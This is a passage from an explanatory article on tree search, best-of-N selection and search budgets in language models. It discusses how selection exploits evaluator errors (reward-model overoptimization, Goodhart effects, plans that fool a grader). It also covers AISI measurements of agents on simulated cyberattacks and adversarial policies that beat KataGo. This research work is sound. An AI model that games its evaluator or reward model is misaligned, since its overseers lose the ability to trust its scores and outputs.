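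### Why DeepSeek turned away from tree search

The Chinese developer DeepSeek listed MCTS among the methods that failed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model that learned to reason at length. The researchers had the model tag its reasoning steps, used a value model to guide a search for answers, trained both models on the results and repeated the process, much as AlphaZero does.

They reported two obstacles to scaling this up. First, the space of possible texts was exponentially larger than the space of chess moves. They limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck on a mediocre solution. Second, the value model influenced every step of the search, and it was difficult to train one that could judge fine-grained steps. Without a better value model, the search produced no better training data, so the cycle of improvement that had worked for AlphaGo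 stalled.

DeepSeek instead trained the model on complete answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and simple rules score each one by checking its final result or testing its code. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. This removes the need to score partial arguments. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the model can learn to exploit their errors in large-scale training. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

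rStar-Math appeared in the same month with the opposite conclusion. The two results are compatible. Guan and colleagues worked only on mathematics with known answers, ran code at every step and trained their evaluator to rank steps instead of giving exact scores. DeepSeek wanted a method that would keep improving a much larger model, and its paper accepts that MCTS can help at decision time when a good value model already exists. It gives no figures for the failed experiments, so it is hard to judge whether a better evaluator would have rescued them. The AIME scores of the two systems don't settle the matter either, because DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion parameters.

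### What developers have documented

A user who waits a minute for one answer can't tell which of three processes produced it. The system may have run an explicit tree search, in which a program stores partial solutions with their scores and visit counts. It may have generated several complete answers in parallel and selected one. Or the model may have written a single long chain of reasoning in which it tried an idea, found a problem with it and tried a different one.

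A long chain of thought can resemble a tree search, but no outside program compares the branches. The model's own predictions determine when it abandons an idea. The failed attempt stays in the text and can influence what comes next, whereas the branches from a node in an ordinary search tree don't affect each other's text. The search budget for a long chain is the number of tokens the model may write.

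OpenAI documented two of these processes for o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. On AIME 2024, it scored 74% with a single chain of reasoning, 83% with a majority vote over 64 chains, and 93% when a learned scoring function selected from 1,000 chains. Though dated, these figures show how much a benchmark score can depend on the method used to sample and select answers.

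A published score may also come from a procedure that the released product doesn't use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported a result on science questions that used 256 samples and a learned scoring model, but said the released model didn't offer this kind of sampling. In 2025, Google described Gemini's Deep Think mode as generating many ideas in parallel and revising or combining them. That description fits parallel sampling better than a single chain of reasoning, but it omits how the system scores the ideas and whether it keeps them in a tree.

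Google DeepMind, in contrast, described an explicit tree search in AlphaProof's *Nature* paper. It also documented explicit search in AlphaEvolve (2025), though that search is evolutionary rather than MCTS. AlphaEvolve stores programs in a database, uses Gemini models to modify them and runs automatic tests to choose which to build on.

These documents cannot show how the models released in 2026 work. A developer may add a selector, remove one or train the model to do more in a single chain without changing the product's name. A "thinking" setting or a long wait is not evidence that a system uses tree search.

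### When search pays

Tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report typical gains of 10–40% in mathematics and programming over taking the model's most likely answer. For open-ended writing without a clear standard of correctness, the gains are usually marginal. Search wastes computation on easy questions, and it does poorly when checking uses so much computation that little remains for exploring. In the work Wei and colleagues reviewed, spending about 20–30% of the computation on evaluation gave good results.

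Partial plans may not be easy to check, even when complete ones are. In *PlanGEN*, Parmar, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro plan meetings and trips under constraints such as opening hours and the length of a stay. A second call to the model listed the constraints, and a third scored each plan against them. One version used this scorer for best-of-N, and another used it for tree-of-thought, a search that scores every possible next step and continues from the best one.

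| Method | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without search | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Tree-of-thought | 34.9% | 31.7% |
| Best-of-N | 43.8% | 41.6% |

The tree search did worse than no search. This is probably because a partial schedule can look fine even when it leaves no room for a later appointment. On olympiad mathematics, where the scorer could check each step as it was written, the two search methods scored less than a point apart.

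Another problem is that ordinary MCTS uses a fixed token budget only to decide when to stop, so it may open new branches shortly before the tokens run out and never finish them. Miyamoto and colleagues' method, budget-guided MCTS, multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ, the fraction of the budget that remains, so it explores less as the budget shrinks. It also gives unfinished nodes deeper in the tree a bonus that grows as ρ falls, which pushes the search towards complete answers.

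The program also decides when to widen the tree. The option of adding a new branch at a node has the score

μ + λ·ρ·σ²,

where μ is the average score of the existing branches, σ² is their variance and λ is a constant. When the existing branches disagree, another one is worth trying, but only while enough budget remains to develop it.

Qwen3-32B was right 73.1% of the time on the hardest problems from the MATH subset when it gave a single answer without search.

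| Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with a reward model | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary MCTS | 70.4% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

With 10,000 tokens, ordinary MCTS did worse than a single answer, and it overtook repeated sampling only at 20,000. Budget-guided search was ahead at every budget in this comparison, but with Llama-3.1-8B and 30,000 tokens, repeated sampling did slightly better, at 45.0% against 44.3%.

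The budgets in these tests count only the tokens that the generator writes, not its input or the reward model's scoring of every new node. Miyamoto and colleagues also switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it would have used up much of the budget. Their results therefore can't show whether tree search is a better use of 30,000 tokens than one long chain of reasoning.

Whether the extra tokens are worth buying depends on how much a mistake would cost. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, budget-guided search with 30,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 26.7% with a single answer to 35.0%. Repeated sampling with the same number of tokens reached 30.6%, so more than half of the improvement came from the tree. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, each search costs 60 cents, or about $7 for every additional correct answer, excluding the reward model. That is very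 little to spend on a fault in a payroll system, though too much for a homework question.

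## How selection exploits errors in the evaluator

A plan can get a high score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Choosing the highest score favours both kinds of plan, so selected plans tend to be more overrated than plans in general. This happens even if the evaluator has no overall bias.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a generator proposes plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores each plan at its true value plus an independent random error drawn from the same distribution, so it is right on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

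Suppose each plan's true value and the evaluator's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the plan's score is their sum. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top-scoring plan among 100 scores about 3.5 on average. Value and error vary equally, so each supplies half of that score on average, and the plan is worth only about 1.8. That is much better than a random plan, which is worth 0 on average, but a perfect evaluator would have found a plan worth about 2.5.

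Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and Khalaf and colleagues write that best-of-N has the same problem.

The larger the errors, the less of a candidate's score reflects its true value. If values and errors are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected share that does is the variance of the values divided by the variance of the scores. When the values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, this share is 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average score of 5.6 and an average true value of 1.1.

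A designer who knows this share can correct the forecast. In the original example, halving every score gives the right expected value for each plan, but it leaves the order unchanged, so the same plan wins. The correction changes the choice only if the evaluator is less reliable for some plans than for others. For example, a plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.8, so it loses to a plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 1, which has an expected value of 1.5.

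### Rare plans that fool the evaluator

When the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, extra candidates always help. The highest-scoring plan among 1,000 is worth 2.3. Now suppose that the evaluator gives one plan in 1,000 the highest possible score, though it is worth no more than an average plan.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one fools the evaluator | Winner's average value without such plans | Winner's average value with them |
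|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The best number of candidates is between 100 and 200. With 10,000, the system does no better than picking a plan at random. If the plans that fool the evaluator are also harmful, it does worse.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this. A developer who checks the evaluator on 100 random plans has a 90% chance of finding none that fool it.

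### Light and heavy tails

The two examples differ in how likely very large errors are, which depends on the *tail* of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether strong selection helps at all can depend on the tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, an adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

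A plan could score at least 10 because its value and error are each at least 5, or because it is an ordinary plan with an error of at least 10. If value and error are both standard normal, the first case is about ten billion times as likely as the second. But if the value is still normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the second case is over 400,000 times as likely as the first, so an extreme score indicates an extreme error.

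Kwa and colleagues prove two results about selection by threshold, in which a system picks at random among the plans that score above some level. Both results assume that errors are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to that of a random plan. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. Best-of-N behaves similarly, because its winner usually scores near the level that only one plan in N exceeds.

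Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. When developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, they often penalize its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence. Suppose the original model scores above x with probability 1/x³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. If the trained model does so 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average rises by as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

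Best-of-N cannot do this with a modest budget, since it makes no output more than N times as probable as before. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1% would take at least ten million candidates. Kwa and colleagues also prove only that such models exist, and training might not find them.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and so did most of the scores for random strings of tokens, although one plot was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to exploit. A model that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by more than 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. Both reward models were small by current standards, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and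 the search could not cover every possible string.

Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, true value is standard normal, and the evaluator scores plans perfectly unless their value lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of value. Yet the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre plans with large errors, because these are more common than truly outstanding plans. However strong the selection, the winner's expected value therefore levels off. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but selection also favours the upper end of the noisy range, so the limit is 1.)

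### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, as the true values. They recorded which response the gold model scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected the responses with the highest proxy scores and measured their gold scores.

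For best-of-N, the improvement in the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly exploitation of errors cancels it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

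The gain can decline slowly after its peak. If the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, 81% of the peak gain would remain at 10,000 candidates, and it would take about 24 million candidates to lose all of it. This decline is far milder than in the example with plans that fool the evaluator completely.

Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, though its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning, and its gold score then rose and fell over a much larger divergence than with best-of-N. Penalizing divergence worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.

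As Gao and colleagues point out, independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because they slow the improvement but never reverse it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on true value, so that features that raise the proxy score also make a response worse. For example, if a reward model gives long answers higher scores, selection can pick answers padded with useless text.

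Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimize too. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also described how win rates judged by GPT-4 changed as the model diverged from its starting point. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

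Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. They prove, for normally distributed true values, that the gain is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the amount of data sets a ceiling on the gain, which harder selection can't raise. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

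Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Experiments on the role of data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The highest gain closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the preference labels were noisy, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly in every test. The preferences came from a model, as in the 2022 experiments, and no one has yet repeated the work with human judgments.

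### Choosing the number of candidates

Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of true scores to decide how strongly to select. They rank plans by proxy score and let u be a plan's position, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Suppose a plan's true value equals u up to 0.95, but the top 5% of plans are worthless. The candidate with the highest proxy score then has an average true value of 0.45 with one candidate, 0.62 with four, 0.39 with 16 and 0.07 with 50.

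Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the peak by solving

∫ r(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u<sup>N−1</sup> du = 0,

where r(u) is the true value of plans at position u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Increasing N shifts probability from low positions, where 1 + N ln u is negative, to high ones, where it is positive. At the best N, the value gained from this shift equals the value lost. In the example the solution is 3.94, which rounds to four candidates.

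Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem that allows four cases as the number of candidate plans, N, grows, although they describe overoptimization as inevitable. The true value of the selected plan can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A decline is certain if, at some N, the selected plans are better on average than the plans at the very top of the evaluator's ranking, because selection returns only those top plans once N is large enough.

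According to the theorem, there is also never more than one turning point for any bounded true value, but this is too broad. Suppose good plans lie between positions 0.4 and 0.9 and above 0.999, and all others are bad. The chance of selecting a good plan is 50% with one candidate, 67% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. The claim holds when true value rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it. Otherwise the equation can have several solutions, and a developer has to compare them.

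The researchers also tested a softer rule, which selects a candidate at random with probability proportional to e<sup>λ·score</sup>. With λ at 0 the rule ignores the scores, and with a very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-N. In one experiment, they made true value fall as the proxy score rose among the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With a well-chosen λ and around 50 or more candidates, the softer rule gained about 10% more true value than best-of-N. In another experiment, they trained proxies on a gold model's preferences. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select by score at all.

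This kind of calibration can only account for errors that appear in the sample. If a developer checks 10,000 plans and none fools the evaluator, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a sample of 10,000 would contain no such plans about 5% of the time. A set of 1,000 candidates would then include at least one plan that fools the evaluator 26% of the time.

### Good branches that the search discards

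In a guided search, the evaluator can also underrate a good partial plan, so the program drops it without exploring it further. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the program has a 10% chance of discarding every branch that could still succeed. A good branch then survives to the end only 35% of the time.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how selection exploits evaluator errors using *beam search*. At every step, the program generates eight continuations of each partial solution, scores them and keeps the best eighth. They tested two kinds of evaluator, a process reward model and a value model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

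The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between beam search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems. Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
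| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no such problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search performed better when the program could generate only one solution, and worse when it could generate 32. The losses were smallest on the easiest problems, although developers most want search for the hard ones. Beam search also required more computation because it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

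To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by the value model, the program had generated valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. As the number of candidate first steps grew towards 256, valid ones appeared on more problems, but the evaluator's success at keeping one barely rose and sometimes fell. In preliminary tests, two simple ways of relying less on the evaluator helped.

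These figures measure coverage, so they show that search lost good solutions, but they don't show that repeated sampling gives a user better answers, because someone still has to pick one of the 32. In Miyamoto and colleagues' tests, where a reward model also chose the final answer, ordinary MCTS with Qwen3-32B did better than repeated sampling at the larger budgets. MCTS is also less exposed to this fault than beam search because it can return to an underrated branch, whereas beam search discards branches permanently.

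### Maximizing a grader over every plan

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) considers the extreme case of a system that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score. He argues that such a system will find a plan that scores highly because of an error in its evaluator, which he calls the *grader*.

With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> plans. For the selection to be safe, the grader must not rate any bad plan above the best good one. Turner doubts that anyone can build such a grader for open-ended tasks. If the task is to make diamonds, the top score will go to a plan that makes the grader vastly overestimate the number of diamonds. This can happen without any hardware tampering, because the grader may be a calculation inside the planner, and the plan only has to be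 one that the calculation overrates.

Turner accepts that useful systems will plan, but objects to making a high grade the system's goal. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer he finds ways to impress her without working. A child with bad values would also be dangerous. A commenter asked how to produce the first child. Turner has proposed a way to train an AI that values diamonds themselves, but says he has no method that captures the benefits of search without the risks.

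The same commenter argued that a system which maximizes will outcompete one that doesn't, so safety shouldn't require giving up maximization. Turner replied that maximizing over everything wastes effort, because the system has to search for misleading plans while defending its grader against them. The experiments support Turner when the reward model is flawed, since harder selection eventually lowers true value and limiting selection before that point sacrifices no true value. They support the commenter when the evaluator is an exact proof checker, since more search can only find more valid proofs.

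Turner also argues that a generator and a grader aren't separate parts that a designer can swap at will, because training shapes them together. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, and they also think of different plans. Similarly, a system rewarded in training for high grades would learn to propose studying the grader, while one rewarded for making diamonds would mostly propose ways to make diamonds.

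This is too strong as a claim about code, since Guan and colleagues greatly improved rStar-Math by replacing its evaluator and keeping its generator. But a generator retains the effects of its training when a developer gives it a new evaluator, and this matters for the most obvious reply to Turner.

### Drawing only a few plans

No practical planner considers every plan, as Turner notes, and he says he usually considers at most three. If one plan in 1,000 fools the evaluator, a planner that considers three will include such a plan only 0.3% of the time.

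That figure assumes the generator has not learned from the evaluator. Suppose developers run best-of-100 and then train the generator to imitate the winning plans. Of those winners, 9.5% fool the evaluator, so a generator that imitates them exactly will propose such plans at the same rate. A set of three candidates will then contain at least one such plan 26% of the time. A small search budget therefore limits exploitation during the current decision, but it doesn't undo selection during training.

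A commenter argued that societies regularly produce dangerous ideologies even though each person considers few ideas, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to consider as many ideas as a society does. Turner answered that most of these cases involve somebody deliberately trying to persuade others, but said the history of religions made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed. The commenter also noted that charitable funders read many proposals, some written to exploit their judgment, and respond by making their evaluation stricter. Turner argued that funders have to do this because such applicants already exist, but that a designer has no reason to build one like them into an AI.

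### Scoring plans for being ordinary

A planner can also favor plans that its generator would normally produce. One way is to choose the probability distribution over plans that maximizes the expected score minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator. To get this distribution, the planner multiplies each plan's original probability by e<sup>score</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1.

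Choosing plans at random, with higher-scoring plans made more likely, works only if the evaluator's errors are not too large. Suppose each plan's original probability is multiplied by e raised to its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If ordinary plans score 0 and a plan that fools the evaluator starts with a probability of one in a million, a score of 10 raises that plan's probability to about 2%, and a score of 20 raises it to 99.8%. In the comments on Turner's post, one reader proposed a soft choice of this kind in place of strict maximization, and another replied that it makes little difference when one option's estimated value is vastly higher than the rest.

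The measure of ordinariness can also have errors. Suppose a program scores each essay by adding a rating of how warmly it praises a company to its log probability under a language model, then searches for the essay with the highest total. It might find one that repeats the word "good" 600 times. After a few repetitions, a language model can give each further "good" a high probability, so the whole string can be rated more ordinary than any particular well-written essay. Drawing five essays from the model and keeping the warmest would almost never produce that string. Quantilizers also sample instead of searching for the highest score, choosing at random among the better plans that a generator normally produces.

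## What a larger search budget changes

A trained network's performance depends on how much search goes into each decision. In DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with tree search, while its network alone, with the same weights, had a rating of 3,055. A player with a 400-point lead in Elo should win about ten games for every one it loses. If the formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

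Language models gain less, but the pattern is similar. In Miyamoto and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved 22.4% of the hardest problems from the MATH subset when it gave one answer without search. With ordinary MCTS, it solved 33.3% on a budget of 10,000 tokens, 40.6% on 20,000 and 43.0% on 30,000, so each additional 10,000 tokens helped less than the last.

### Paying for strength in training or in search

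*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the extent to which search can replace training. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied the size of their search trees from 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, searching about 15 times as much made up for each tenfold reduction in training compute.

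Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation for the result is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might come up. A developer trains the network once, but the operator has to run a search for every decision, so somebody with a single important question can use far more search on it than a company that answers a billion small ones can use on each question.

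Jones also noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, since the player with more compute would hold two-thirds of the numbers. This toy game is best-of-N with a perfect evaluator. Jones thought its match with Hex might be a coincidence, but the game is still useful for comparison. A player with ten times as many draws as its opponent would win ten games out of eleven, a lead of 400 Elo points.

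*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) applies this kind of measure to four AI agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving as the budget grew, but at the largest budgets they gained less than 400 points for every tenfold increase. At that point, an operator would do better to start several new attempts than to extend an old one, provided there is a way to identify the best result.

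### Open problems at $300 each

The effect of the search budget is easy to see in mathematics with an exact checker, because extra search cannot produce a false success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

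A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also made less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Astra solved five across all attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
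| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have cut it off. Repetition also mattered, because two of the three attempts at problems 548 and 571 failed. But the returns were poor, since all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 172 attempts at other problems failed.

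A pricing mistake allows a cleaner comparison of two budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they metered Astra's spending at an older model's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's. The older prices turned out to be about half as high, so the failed attempts in the benchmark run had used $545 to $572 each. During that run, Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the score because it cost $405, above the $300 limit. Astra therefore solved two problems within $300 and three within about $550 in the same 68 attempts. Its budget display was also wrong, and it might have paced itself differently with the right figures.

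According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Those solutions came from separate efforts, so they can't show how a larger budget would have affected the version of Astra that Epoch AI tested. But they make September's 3% result a poor guide to what AI systems could achieve on these problems.

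### Token budgets in simulated cyber attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the same effect on a more dangerous ability, carrying out cyberattacks. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. Better models also completed more steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8.

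A later briefing, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect of token budgets as *time horizons*. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress in the field look faster, with a trend in horizons about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

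AISI found a likely reason. The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Because newer models are the ones that can do those tasks, a low limit understates their ability more than that of older models.

AISI used the lower limit in earlier work because, without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit made models comparable but understated what they could do.

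### Where more tokens stop helping

The agents in these tests spend their tokens on one long attempt instead of using MCTS. During the attempt, they run tools, summarise earlier work when it no longer fits in the context, and try again after a failure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of scaling in several fields. The table gives the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the most that evaluators usually allow to a much larger one.

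| Benchmark | Usual tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

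The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, which partly explains their small gains. That does not explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's briefing suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. The figure for FrontierMath comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

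These scores also resemble coverage more than the success rate a user would see. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct, even when the agent never learned which one was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

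Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, is still the right measure for a hacker, because the hacker can see which exploit worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, where trying an answer doesn't reveal whether it is right, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A patient who asks a medical question doesn't get that feedback.

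More tokens also don't guarantee new ideas. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents whose job is to improve other AI models. One type of agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline, which helped on easier targets, but the gains soon leveled off on harder ones. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

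### Attacks that deep search did not stop

Search can correct some of a network's mistakes because it goes beyond the network's initial evaluation of a position. Attacks on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, give a measure of how much search can correct.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method with two changes:

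- The attacker played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but couldn't see the weights.

The attacker started with random weights, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, they moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

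The resulting program loses to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot with it, even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

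Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. First, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. Second, the researchers trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. Third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's architecture.

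| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, attacker A | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, attacker B | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, attacker B | 4,096 | 4% |
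| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Search clearly helped. Against attacker B, eight times as many simulations turned a likely defeat into an almost certain win. Against the original attacker, however, KataGo still lost most games with ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer. (The rates for one million and ten million come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be chance.)

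More search probably fixed only part of the problem because KataGo's value network misjudges positions that contain a ring of stones, and averaging the values of those positions doesn't remove an error they all share. The search can correct the error only when a line of play reaches the capture, and low priors on the dangerous moves may delay that.

After training against an attacker, KataGo rarely lost to it, provided KataGo searched a little. But each new attacker found a variation that human players would regard as the same trick. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove this weakness, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

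### When rare behaviour becomes common

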